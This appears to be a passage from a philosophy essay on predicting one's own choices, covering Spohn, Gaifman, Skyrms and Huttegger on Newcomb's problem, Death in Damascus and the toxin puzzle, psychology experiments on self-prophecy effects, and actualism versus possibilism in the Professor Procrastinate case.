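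He derives this principle from his claim that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. In the theory of causal graphs he uses, an arrow from deliberation to act requires a probability of the act given each way the deliberation might go, so a model without such probabilities cannot have the arrow. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, points out that the computer scientist Judea Pearl reaches the same graph by a different argument. Pearl imagines an observer who gains the power to set one of the variables at will. The observer should then delete the arrows into that variable from its former causes, because they no longer control it.

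The deletion also changes the probabilities. Write c for Ann's character, d for her deliberation, b for Ben's prediction, f for the firm's plans, j for the job and w for the commute. Ben's probability for a complete course of events has one factor for each of these:

P(c) P(d | c) P(b | c) P(f) P(j | d) P(w | j, f)

Ann drops P(j | d), the factor for her own act, and keeps the others.

Suppose that she is equally likely to be bold or cautious. If she is bold, her deliberation leads her to L 90% of the time, and if she is cautious, it leads her to R 90% of the time. Ben predicts L for a bold Ann and R for a cautious one. In his graph, her taking L is then strong evidence that he predicted it:

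P(bold | L) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

In Ann's graph, no path connects her act to Ben's prediction, so the chance that he predicted L is 50% whichever job she takes. The commute still depends on the job, because the graph keeps the arrow between them. Ann can therefore work out the consequences of taking each job without working out what would lead her to take it. Her analysis leaves out all the causes of her act, so it does not have to include itself.

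She does not have to ignore her character either. If cautious people tend to be unhappy in jobs like L, the graph should also have an arrow from her character to her happiness, and that arrow stays because it doesn't point to her act.

### Uncaused, or only missing its causes?

Spohn thinks the core of free will is that an act is uncaused in the agent's view but caused, and perhaps fully determined, in the observer's. Immanuel Kant had reconciled freedom with determinism by assigning them to two different worlds. Spohn finds this absurd and thinks one world seen from two perspectives is enough to reconcile them.

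Spohn himself raises the obvious objection that Ann's graph is merely an incomplete version of Ben's. He grants that Ben has the complete causal picture but denies that it is the primary one. Ideally, he says, people's beliefs and desires cause their actions in the way decision theory recommends. So explaining actions requires a theory of what people *should* do, which serves as an idealisation, as frictionless motion does in physics. What people should do is a normative question, which no observer, not even Laplace's demon, can answer by observation alone. The demon could know the position of every particle and still be unable to predict whether someone will be happy tomorrow if it lacked the concept of happiness. Similarly, to understand talk of what people ought to do, it would have to ask normative questions itself.

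If this is right, Ben needs normative concepts to complete his account of Ann. But it doesn't follow that her act lacks causes. Spohn says that when we call our actions first causes, we speak the truth from our own perspective. That seems too strong, because Ann can use Spohn's graph while believing that her act has causes the graph omits.

Even so, the omission is unlike most gaps in her knowledge. Learning that the firm was about to move would help her compare the jobs, but learning how her deliberation leads to her act would not, even if she could learn it in time. That knowledge would help answer Ben's question of what she will do.

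### Gaifman's rule against circular reasons

Gaifman reaches a similar position by considering reasons instead of causes. He puts every choice in the form "I make A true, for reasons R" and requires that R not refer, directly or indirectly, to the choosing of A. Ann may therefore take L because of its salary, but not because she is going to choose it. This rule excludes her original plan without any argument about regresses or simulations.

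In one of his examples, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it with $500 interest. Cassandra, who is known for predicting people's behaviour, warns Eve that he probably won't keep his promise. She adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions. Without such an expert she follows her heart, which tells her to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight, but Eve's choice will add a ninth result:

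| Eve's choice | Cassandra's record afterwards | What Eve's rule then recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Lends the money | 8 out of 9 (89%) | Heed the warning and refuse |
| Refuses | 7 out of 9 (78%) | Follow her heart and lend |

Whichever Eve chooses, she will wish she had chosen the other. Gaifman answers that Eve cannot use an expert's advice to guide a choice and also use that choice to test the expert. She should leave the second prediction out of her reasoning. Cassandra's record is then seven out of eight, and Eve refuses the loan.

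Gaifman allows an exception for choices meant to send a message. He might go to the airport to meet a friend who could easily manage alone, because he wants her to know that he chose to come. He may refer to his own choosing here because it affects what she believes.

Gaifman also describes a case where it is reasonable to act on a prediction of one's own choice. Suppose Ann has settled on a formula for comparing the jobs, such as salary minus the cost of travel, but is slow at arithmetic. A quicker friend, who knows the formula and the figures, tells her that she will choose L. Ann can sign for L without finishing the sum. In his view, she made her choice when she settled on the formula, and she is only using her friend as a calculator. Unlike the rule "do whatever I am going to do", the formula picks out a job whether or not anyone predicts the result.

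The rule also applies to probabilities. If Ann judges that her choice has no bearing on some fact, Gaifman requires her to treat the two as independent, meaning that neither is evidence about the other. He allows her to have a credence about her choice as long as it doesn't affect her deliberation. But she must first decide which facts her choice has a bearing on. Causal relations usually determine this, though philosophers disagree about whether they do in Newcomb's problem.

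### One box or two

In Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Evidential decision theory, the main rival of causal decision theory, tells agents to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calculates the values:

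One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

Both boxes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

On these figures she should take one box. But if she deletes the arrows into her act, nothing connects the act to the prediction, and the chance that the million is there is the same number, q, whichever act she chooses. Taking one box then has an expected value of $1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000.

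Spohn accepted this reasoning from 1976 and was, in his words, an ardent two-boxer. But people who take one box usually leave with a million, which is awkward for two-boxers. David Lewis replied that the game rewards irrationality and that two-boxers are not to blame for that. Spohn came to find such replies self-pitying, and by 2012 he was arguing that causal decision theorists should take one box.

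### Putting the decision back into the model

Spohn reaches this new conclusion by using a reflexive decision model, which includes a cause of the act that his earlier models left out. That cause is the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to a decision.

He thinks the idea is clearest in a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan at midnight will show whether you have the intention, and you can keep the money even if you don't drink. If you make your decision at noon, the scan is over and you have no reason to drink. But if you make it before midnight, the decision causes both the scan result and the drinking:

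```
decision --> scan result --> reward
    |
    +--> drinking --> illness
```

The money outweighs the illness, so Spohn says you should decide to drink. He takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider, so you empty the glass at noon.

He then applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem. In 1982 Ellery Eells had traced the predictor's success to a hidden factor that influences both the prediction and the agent's decision:

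```
hidden factor --> decision --> boxes taken
    |
    +--> prediction
```

In this graph, deciding differently would not change the prediction, so the agent should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision situation itself influences the prediction:

```
decision --> boxes taken
    |
    +--> prediction
```

In this graph, deciding on one box helps bring about the million by ordinary forward causation, so causal decision theory recommends it. When Spohn removes the decision to get back to a simpler model, he adds an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. The arrow means that the decision caused both, not that the act changes the past. The act is still exogenous in the simpler model, but it is now relevant to the prediction.

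Gaifman's rule seems to forbid what Spohn recommends in the toxin puzzle. Gaifman imagines a device that detects whether he really intends an act for which someone has offered him money. He thinks it would be incoherent to produce the intention just to satisfy the device, because nobody can try to have an intention in order to have it. Spohn himself says in his talk that we don't choose our desires as we choose meals from a menu. He would presumably reply to Gaifman that you decide to *drink*, and that the reward comes from the decision. But the only good thing about drinking is having decided to do it, and Gaifman excludes that kind of reason.

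Spohn's account also has difficulty with the timing in Newcomb's problem. The agent usually hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so it is hard to see how her decision could have influenced what they contain. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one box all along and merely discovers this when she deliberates, just as people believed that there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked them. He admits that being decided without having considered the matter sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that a person can reconsider an earlier view and come to a quite different conclusion.

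Neal's objection seems right for anyone who really deliberates in front of the boxes. A predictor who read Ann's leanings at nine o'clock would not have read the decision she makes at noon. The objection does not affect the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for a decision before the scan.

Neal defends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns in people's behaviour, as a real predictor could. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, an agent in front of the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Causal decision theory then recommends taking one box, because her choice may cause the prediction that determines what goes into the box.

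Gaifman takes one box for another reason. If he repeatedly saw people who took one box get rich and people who took two find the closed box empty, he would conclude that the choice has a bearing on the contents, even if he could not explain how, so his independence rule would not apply.

A reflexive model contains a model of the agent's own decision, but Spohn avoids the endless series of simulated Anns by making the inner model simpler than the outer one. The inner model contains Ann's options, their consequences, and her beliefs and desires, but no further model of her deciding, so the series stops after one level. Spohn observes that someone who models reflection can never take what is reflected on to be the whole reflective state. Ann can solve the inner model by comparing salaries and commutes, which gives her a starting point that the simulated Anns lacked.

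For Ann, the reflexive model matters only if deciding has effects apart from the act itself. For example, her mother might tell from Ann's voice at eleven o'clock what she has decided, and be upset before Ann has signed anything. Spohn thinks such effects are common, because we read people's intentions from their faces and gestures as well as from what they do.

### Letting credence and choice adjust to each other

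Skyrms keeps the agent's credence about her own act in the model and lets it change as she deliberates. The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published it in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago, that reliably predicts where people will be, and the man will die if Death is waiting in the city he chooses. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives survival a value of 10 and the journey a cost of 1:

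| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| The man stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| The man goes to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. If he thinks the book is never wrong, p is also his credence that Death is waiting there. The expected utilities are:

U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − p) − 1

U(Damascus) = 10p

At p = 0.9, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 9, so he should stay in Damascus. But as he becomes confident that he will stay, he gains evidence that Death will be in Damascus, and Aleppo looks better. If he always became certain that he would do whatever looked best at the moment, he would keep changing his mind forever.

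Skyrms has him change his credence by degrees. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that the man raises his credence in an act only if it looks better than the status quo, which is what he currently expects from the whole situation:

Status quo = p U(Aleppo) + (1 − p) U(Damascus)

An act's gain is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. One of Skyrms's rules, named after the mathematician John Nash, then gives the new credence. With a step size of 0.1, it is:

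new p = (p + 0.1 × gain of Aleppo) / (1 + 0.1 × both gains added together)

At p = 0.9 the status quo is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Damascus beats it by 8.1 and Aleppo does not beat it, so the new p is 0.9/1.81, or about 0.50. He then recalculates both utilities and applies the rule again:

| p | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | New p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 4.03 | 4.97 | 0.47 |
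| 0.47 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 0.46 |
| 0.45 (resting point) | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0.45 |

(The utilities come from unrounded values of p.) If he starts at 0.10 instead, one step takes him almost to 0.45. Khan puts the resting point at 0.474 for a Death who is right 99% of the time, but the payoffs in the table imply about 0.45 in that case too.

With a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, the man overshoots each time, and his credence ends up swinging between about 0.10 and 0.88 for ever. As Armendt notes, deliberation in separate steps can oscillate like this, whereas continuous deliberation of this kind would always settle in the Damascus problem.

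Each step uses only the credence the man has at that moment, so he can take it without knowing where the process will end.

He also uses his self-prediction only as evidence about where Death is, which helps him work out what each act would bring. Being 90% confident that he will go to Aleppo is never a reason for him to go, and in this case it is a reason to stay, because it is evidence that Death is there.

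In Ann's case the credence matters even less, because L is worth 100 to her and R is worth 97, however likely she is to take either. If she starts at 50% for L, the same rule raises this to 57%, then 62%, and eventually as close to 100% as she likes. Her credence only reflects how far she has deliberated, and she would reach the same conclusion without it. Here her prediction follows from her judgment of which option is best, whereas she had originally planned to choose whatever she predicted.

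The man might also try Spohn's original method and treat his act as exogenous. He would then need a credence that Death is in Aleppo which does not depend on what he is about to do. He would stay if that credence was above 45% and go to Aleppo if it was below. This gives a definite answer unless the credence is exactly 45%, but he has to disregard what his own leanings suggest about where Death is.

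Armendt thinks a rational choice should take account of all the relevant beliefs a person has at the time. He supports this with Andy Egan's story of Mary, who is thinking of shooting her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. Most people who shoot have a brain lesion that both causes murder attempts and spoils their aim. At first Mary thinks she won't shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit. Given those beliefs, causal decision theory recommends shooting. Egan considered this a counterexample to the theory, since shooting seems plainly irrational. Armendt replies that Egan applied the theory's early recommendation to Mary's later beliefs. Once she leans towards shooting, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and when her credence that she would hit falls below 50%, the theory recommends not shooting.

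### Whether a resting point is a decision

At 0.45 the man has no reason to revise his credence further, but he still has to be in one city or the other tomorrow. Armendt says the man must break the tie by simply picking one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks whether indecision is just a set of credences about what one will do, or a special state that some further process has to resolve.

If the man had a suitable chance device, he could decide to let it send him to Aleppo with probability 0.45. That would be a real decision, and 0.45 would be a correct forecast of its outcome. Khan points out that Joyce's theory allows this when such a device is available, whereas in Skyrms's model the man can only go or stay. Armendt considers a version in which Death catches anyone who randomises.

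We get 0.45 by asking which credence in Aleppo would make the two acts look equally good, but without a device it is an odd credence for the man to have. Suppose he knows that when two acts are tied, he is equally likely to pick either. His credence in Aleppo should then be 0.5. But at 0.5 Damascus is worth 5 and Aleppo 4, so the acts are no longer tied. He can keep a credence of 0.45 only if he thinks he is slightly more likely to pick Damascus when the acts are tied, and nothing in his deliberation gives him evidence of that.

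So the resting point is neither a decision nor a well-supported prediction. Once the man picks a city, he will expect to find Death there and wish he had picked the other. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon says it is an open problem how causal decision theorists should respond to such cases.

### When a deliberator should stop revising

Huttegger questions whether a deliberator should stop as soon as the options look equally good. His example is an evidential decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem. Eells and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had hoped to show that she would take both boxes after all. They argued that if she knew her own beliefs and desires well enough, she could learn nothing more from her act about what the predictor had done.

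Let d be the difference that her act makes to the probability of the million: the probability that it is there if she takes one box, minus the probability if she takes both. Then:

Value of both boxes − value of one box = 1,000 − 1,000,000d

With a 90% accurate predictor, d is 0.8 and one box is far better. Taking both becomes better only when d falls below 0.001.

Skyrms assumed that d shrinks towards zero as she becomes nearly certain of either act. Suppose she starts undecided, with d at 0.8. Taking one box looks better, so her credence that she will take both falls, and d falls with it. When d reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good and her credence stops changing, leaving her almost sure that she will take one box. Eells and Jeffrey had expected her to go on to take both.

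Huttegger replies that she has no good reason to stop there. Her act is still evidence about the prediction, so she may have more to learn by thinking. He therefore lets d keep shrinking as she reflects, even while the two acts look equally good. If each round of reflection halved d, it would fall from 0.8 to below 0.001 in ten rounds. She would lean further towards taking one box for nine rounds. After the tenth, taking both would look better, and her credence in taking both would rise towards 1. Huttegger shows that she ends up this way under a wide range of rules, as long as her credence moves towards the act that looks better and d keeps shrinking.

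This is a good objection to stopping early, but the result depends on d becoming small enough, and Huttegger accepts that it may not. An agent might believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she could ever learn by reflection. Her act would then still be evidence about the million when she finished deliberating, and she might take one box. Huttegger says that such a person does not see herself as acting with integrity, by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts. She thinks something else is also influencing her choice. Ann might believe this about herself, since Ben has a perfect record of her brain and she doesn't.

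Khan applies Huttegger's method to the man in Damascus and finds that it gives no single answer. Suppose the man first thinks Death is 90% likely to be in Aleppo if he goes there and 10% likely to be there if he stays. As he reflects, these figures converge until his act is no longer evidence about where Death is. If they meet at 50%, Damascus is worth 5 and Aleppo 4, so he stays. If they meet at 40%, Damascus is worth 4 and Aleppo 5, so he goes.

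In Newcomb's problem it doesn't matter where the two figures meet, because once they do, taking both boxes is always better by $1,000. In Damascus, where they meet determines which city is the better choice, and the payoffs don't determine where they should meet. Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, argue more generally that a decision situation can leave some features of rational deliberation undetermined. Two men with the same preferences and initial beliefs could both follow Huttegger's method, and one could flee to Aleppo while the other stayed in Damascus.

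## Predicting choices one has not yet begun to make

Suppose Ann takes L, and the firm plans to ask her next June whether she wants to move to its office abroad. Today she must choose between a one-year and a three-year lease on a flat, so she would like to know what she will say in June. This time she can finish a forecast and use it to choose a lease.

The waiting argument applied to Ann's morning at the desk because her calculation was part of the deliberation it was about, and that deliberation could not end before the calculation did. Neither condition holds for her June decision. She can finish today's forecast months before she starts weighing the move, and she will not delay the decision for it. She is in roughly the same position toward that decision as Ben was toward her choice of job, and can use the same kind of evidence, such as her record and what she usually cares about. She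 still cannot simulate her whole life up to June, but she needs to predict only one answer.

### Forecasting the later situation

Wolfgang Spohn excludes probabilities for an agent's own acts from the agent's decision model, but he has no objection to Ann's forecast. In his talk on free will, he says the main complaint against this principle has always been that people can obviously assess their own future acts. He agrees that they can, and limits the principle to acts "presently at issue". He adds that predicting a later act depends on predicting the later decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and options the agent will then have.

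For example, Ann may think there is a 70% chance that she will have close friends in the city by June. If she has, staying will seem best to her, and if she hasn't, moving will. If she always does what seems best, her credence that she will stay is 70%, and all her uncertainty is about the situation. If she acts against her own judgment one time in ten, the figure is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

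In June, she will know whether she has friends in the city, and the 66% will not help her choose.

Ann needs evidence about what she will answer in June only because a decision she makes now might not last. If she could decide today to turn down the move, and be sure of sticking to that, she could settle her June answer today, even though she would not give it until then. Any forecast of that answer would follow from her decision.

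### When the agent remembers the forecast

In June, Ann may remember her prediction, and the memory may influence her decision. Oldenquist's regress could then arise again, because the prediction would be one of the causes of that decision.

If she will have forgotten the forecast by then, or if it won't sway her, she can leave it out. If it will sway her, she can look for a fixed point, as a pollster does. Suppose she likes to be consistent, so that the more confidently she remembers predicting that she would stay, the more likely she is to stay. Let p be the probability she forecasts today, and suppose her chance of staying is 0.42 + 0.4p. The forecast is correct when:

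p = 0.42 + 0.4p

This gives p = 0.7. Ann can solve the equation today because the 0.42 comes from what she will think in June about the move, not from the forecast. The deadlock would return only if she resolved to do in June whatever she had predicted. Then any forecast would come true, and she would be making the June decision now by writing one down.

### Does predicting an act change it?

The psychologist S. J. Sherman measured this influence in experiments published in 1980. The Japanese article *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* (Yamaguchi, 2007) describes two of them. In one, callers phoned people chosen at random from a city's telephone directory and asked whether they would agree, if asked, to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48% predicted that they would. Three days later a different caller, apparently unconnected with the first, made the actual request,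 and 31% agreed. Among people who had not been asked for a prediction, only 4% agreed.

The predictions were therefore very poor forecasts of what people do when they aren't asked to predict, but much better ones of what the predictors themselves did. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". He suggested that people who predict an act imagine themselves doing it and think of reasons for it, which makes them more likely to do it later.

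Predicting can also make people less likely to do something. Sherman's assistants asked women students to write an essay in favour of banning men from visiting their halls of residence, whatever their own views. Of those who had first predicted their response, 29% expected to agree to write it, and two weeks later 33% did. Among those who had heard only that such a request might come, 67% agreed. Each group had only 15 to 21 students.

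Yamaguchi concludes from the essay experiment that someone whose forecasts of herself keep coming true may be good at living up to them without being especially good at foreseeing what she would otherwise have done. Of the 15 students who predicted and later received the request, 14 did as they had predicted, which gives a correlation of 0.85 between prediction and act. If predicting had no effect, about 29% would have predicted that they would agree and 67% would have agreed. With rates that far apart, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.46.

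Other psychologists hoped to use the effect to increase voting. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, telephoned 60 students on the evening before the 1984 American presidential election. They asked 32 of the students whether they expected to vote, and all 32 said yes. Four students claimed to have voted elsewhere, which nobody could confirm. Among the rest, 87% of those who had been asked for a prediction voted, compared with 62% of those who had not been asked. A similar experiment on registering to vote found a difference of about ten percentage points, which was small enough to be due to chance.

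The students who said they would vote also had to give their main reason, so giving a reason, rather than making a prediction, might have raised turnout. J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary from a research centre that runs policy experiments, describes a later experiment that tested the two separately. Before a presidential primary in March 2000, Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich had callers ask some voters in a New England town for a prediction, some for a reason, some for both and some for neither. The sample, which J-PAL puts at 1,160 registered voters, was far larger than the one in the 1987 study. The questions had no significant effect on turnout, whether asked separately or together.

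Reviews that pool many experiments have found smaller effects as the methods have become stricter. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests covering about 55,000 people. On average, asking people what they intended or expected to do changed their behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations. That would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to roughly 60%. The estimate fell to 0.15 when they allowed for studies that probably went unpublished. The effect was larger in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17), and it shrank as the time between the question and the act grew.

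Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary under the same title, compared this result with their earlier review of health behaviour, which included only randomised trials and had found an effect of only 0.09. They also point out that researchers often add a test of this effect to a study of something else and do not report it if they find no effect. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, updated that review to 43 trials, including some that asked about attitudes or past behaviour, and the average effect fell to 0.06. In the six trials whose researchers had published their plans in advance, the average was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

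Sherman's volunteers were therefore unusual. For most choices, remembering a forecast probably changes the outcome so little that Ann can ignore it. The regress still prevents her from proving that her list of causes is complete, but she does not need that proof to make a rough forecast.

### Why other people's forecasts can be better

A more serious problem is that people forecast themselves too favourably. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people misjudge themselves or one another when they claim to be kinder than their peers. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reports these results for American students:

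| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for other students | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The students judged other people fairly well but themselves poorly. In one of the voting studies, strangers who knew five facts about a person predicted whether she would vote almost as well as she did herself (the correlations with actual behaviour were 0.48 for strangers' predictions and 0.51 for people's own).

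Dunning thinks people understand how circumstances constrain others but regard their own acts as products of their intentions. In another study, students considered whether they would help someone who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They predicted that 72% of other people would help when alone and 50% would help in a group. The actual rates were 50% and 23%.

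Transparency may explain part of this. If Ann answers a question about June by considering what to do, as she did with the jobs, she learns what seems best today, and her answer doesn't allow for tiredness, company or a change of mind. She would probably predict better by asking what she has done before. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in an article also called *Self-Prediction*, found that people predict themselves better when they attend to how often they have done something in the past. Dunning recommends that people ask what others would do in the same situation, or leave the forecast to someone who knows them a little, so Ann could ask Ben.

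### Planning around one's own bad choice

Once Ann has a reliable forecast of a later choice, she may not like it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described the standard case in their 1986 article *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, the best person for the job, to review a book. Nothing would prevent him from accepting and writing the review, which would be the best outcome. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declined, the editor would find a less suitable reviewer who would write it. Should he accept?

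**Possibilists** say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him, and his unwillingness to complete it is no excuse for not starting. **Actualists** say he ought not to, because what matters is what would actually happen if he accepted, and the book would go unreviewed. Jackson and Pargetter sided with the actualists, holding that he ought to accept-and-write, taken as a whole, but ought not to accept. It sounds odd that someone ought to do two things together but ought not to do the first. Possibilism avoids that oddity, but it implies that he ought to make a promise he knows he will break.

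White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, asks what such a person should do given what he can foresee. The doctrine that deliberating about a choice rules out predicting it does not settle this, because it applies only to the options the professor is choosing among now. He is deciding whether to accept, and his prediction is about whether he will write.

Berislav Marušić thinks it is still wrong to rely on the forecast. If it is up to the professor whether he writes the review, he should decide whether to write it. By consulting evidence instead, he treats the matter as if it were not up to him, which Marušić calls "epistemic evasion". White replies that the professor can regard the later failure as entirely his own fault. On White's view, the professor is admitting only that a decision made today would not settle what he does in the spring, because he would probably abandon it.

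White accepts part of the worry. What a person has reason to do at a given time cannot depend on what he is willing to do at that time. If someone tells you to save a drowning child, "I'm not going to" is no answer. But what he will be willing to do *later* can matter. So in January the professor can cite his future idleness as a reason to decline, but if he accepts anyway and the book arrives in March, he cannot then cite his idleness as a reason not to write.

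A simple way to use the forecast is to compare expected values, as Jackson proposed in a later article. Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, a review by someone else 6, and no review 0. If the probability that he will write the review after accepting is p, accepting is worth 10p, so he should accept if p is above 60%. An unlikely success can still be worth attempting. White imagines Green, who has committed a serious crime and stands outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in he will probably walk out without confessing, but confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

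White thinks this method permits too much. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret and trusts him to keep it, but Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually. He tells it now because doing so will at least impress a popular crowd. The expected values may support him, since a betrayal with some benefit is better than one with none, but he seems to be using his own disloyalty as an opportunity.

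White contrasts Pierre with someone who would like to ring her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel if she does, so she sends an email instead. She prefers the email to a cruel call because it spares her mother's feelings, which is equally a reason to prefer a kind call to a cruel one. Pierre's reason for telling the secret now is that it will impress people. That is a reason against keeping the secret at all, and he already knows that loyalty outweighs that reason.

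White turns the contrast into a rule. Someone who expects to fail at the best course may choose the second-best only if the reasons for it are strong enough without counting any that also favour it over the best course. Otherwise he would benefit from his own failing by getting something he would have had to give up if he were better.

White's rule can change what the professor should do. Suppose accepting brings months of nagging emails from the editor, which make accepting worse by 1 whether or not he writes. If his chance of writing is 65%, accepting is worth 6.5 − 1 = 5.5, and by expected value he should decline and get 6. But avoiding the emails is also a reason to prefer declining over accepting and writing, so White's rule excludes it. If the emails are left out, accepting is worth 6.5, and he is not permitted to decline. If his chance of writing is only 10%, he may decline whether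 or not the emails are counted.

The rule explains what is wrong with Pierre's reasoning, but it also requires the professor, at 65%, to choose the act he expects to turn out worse when everything is counted. White also acknowledges that the rule excludes nothing if all reasons come from a single value, such as total happiness, because then they never really conflict. He finds that view of value implausible, but someone who holds it will see no reason to adopt the rule.

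The rule does not exclude what Patty does in White's last case. Patty is giving up smoking and expects to relapse, so she keeps a nearly full pack to save $10 when she does. Saving money is compatible with quitting for good, so her reason is not opportunistic in White's sense, but the cigarettes make a relapse more likely. White considers adding a second rule, under which people would ignore or discount the cost of failing when an act would help them succeed. Patty would then throw away the cigarettes, though she could still keep an expensive ashtray.

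He is unsure the second rule is necessary, because expected value may already give the right answer. If Patty thinks she has an 80% chance of relapsing, keeping the pack saves her $8 on average. If throwing it away raises her chance of quitting by just one percentage point, she should throw it away as long as quitting is worth more than $800 to her.
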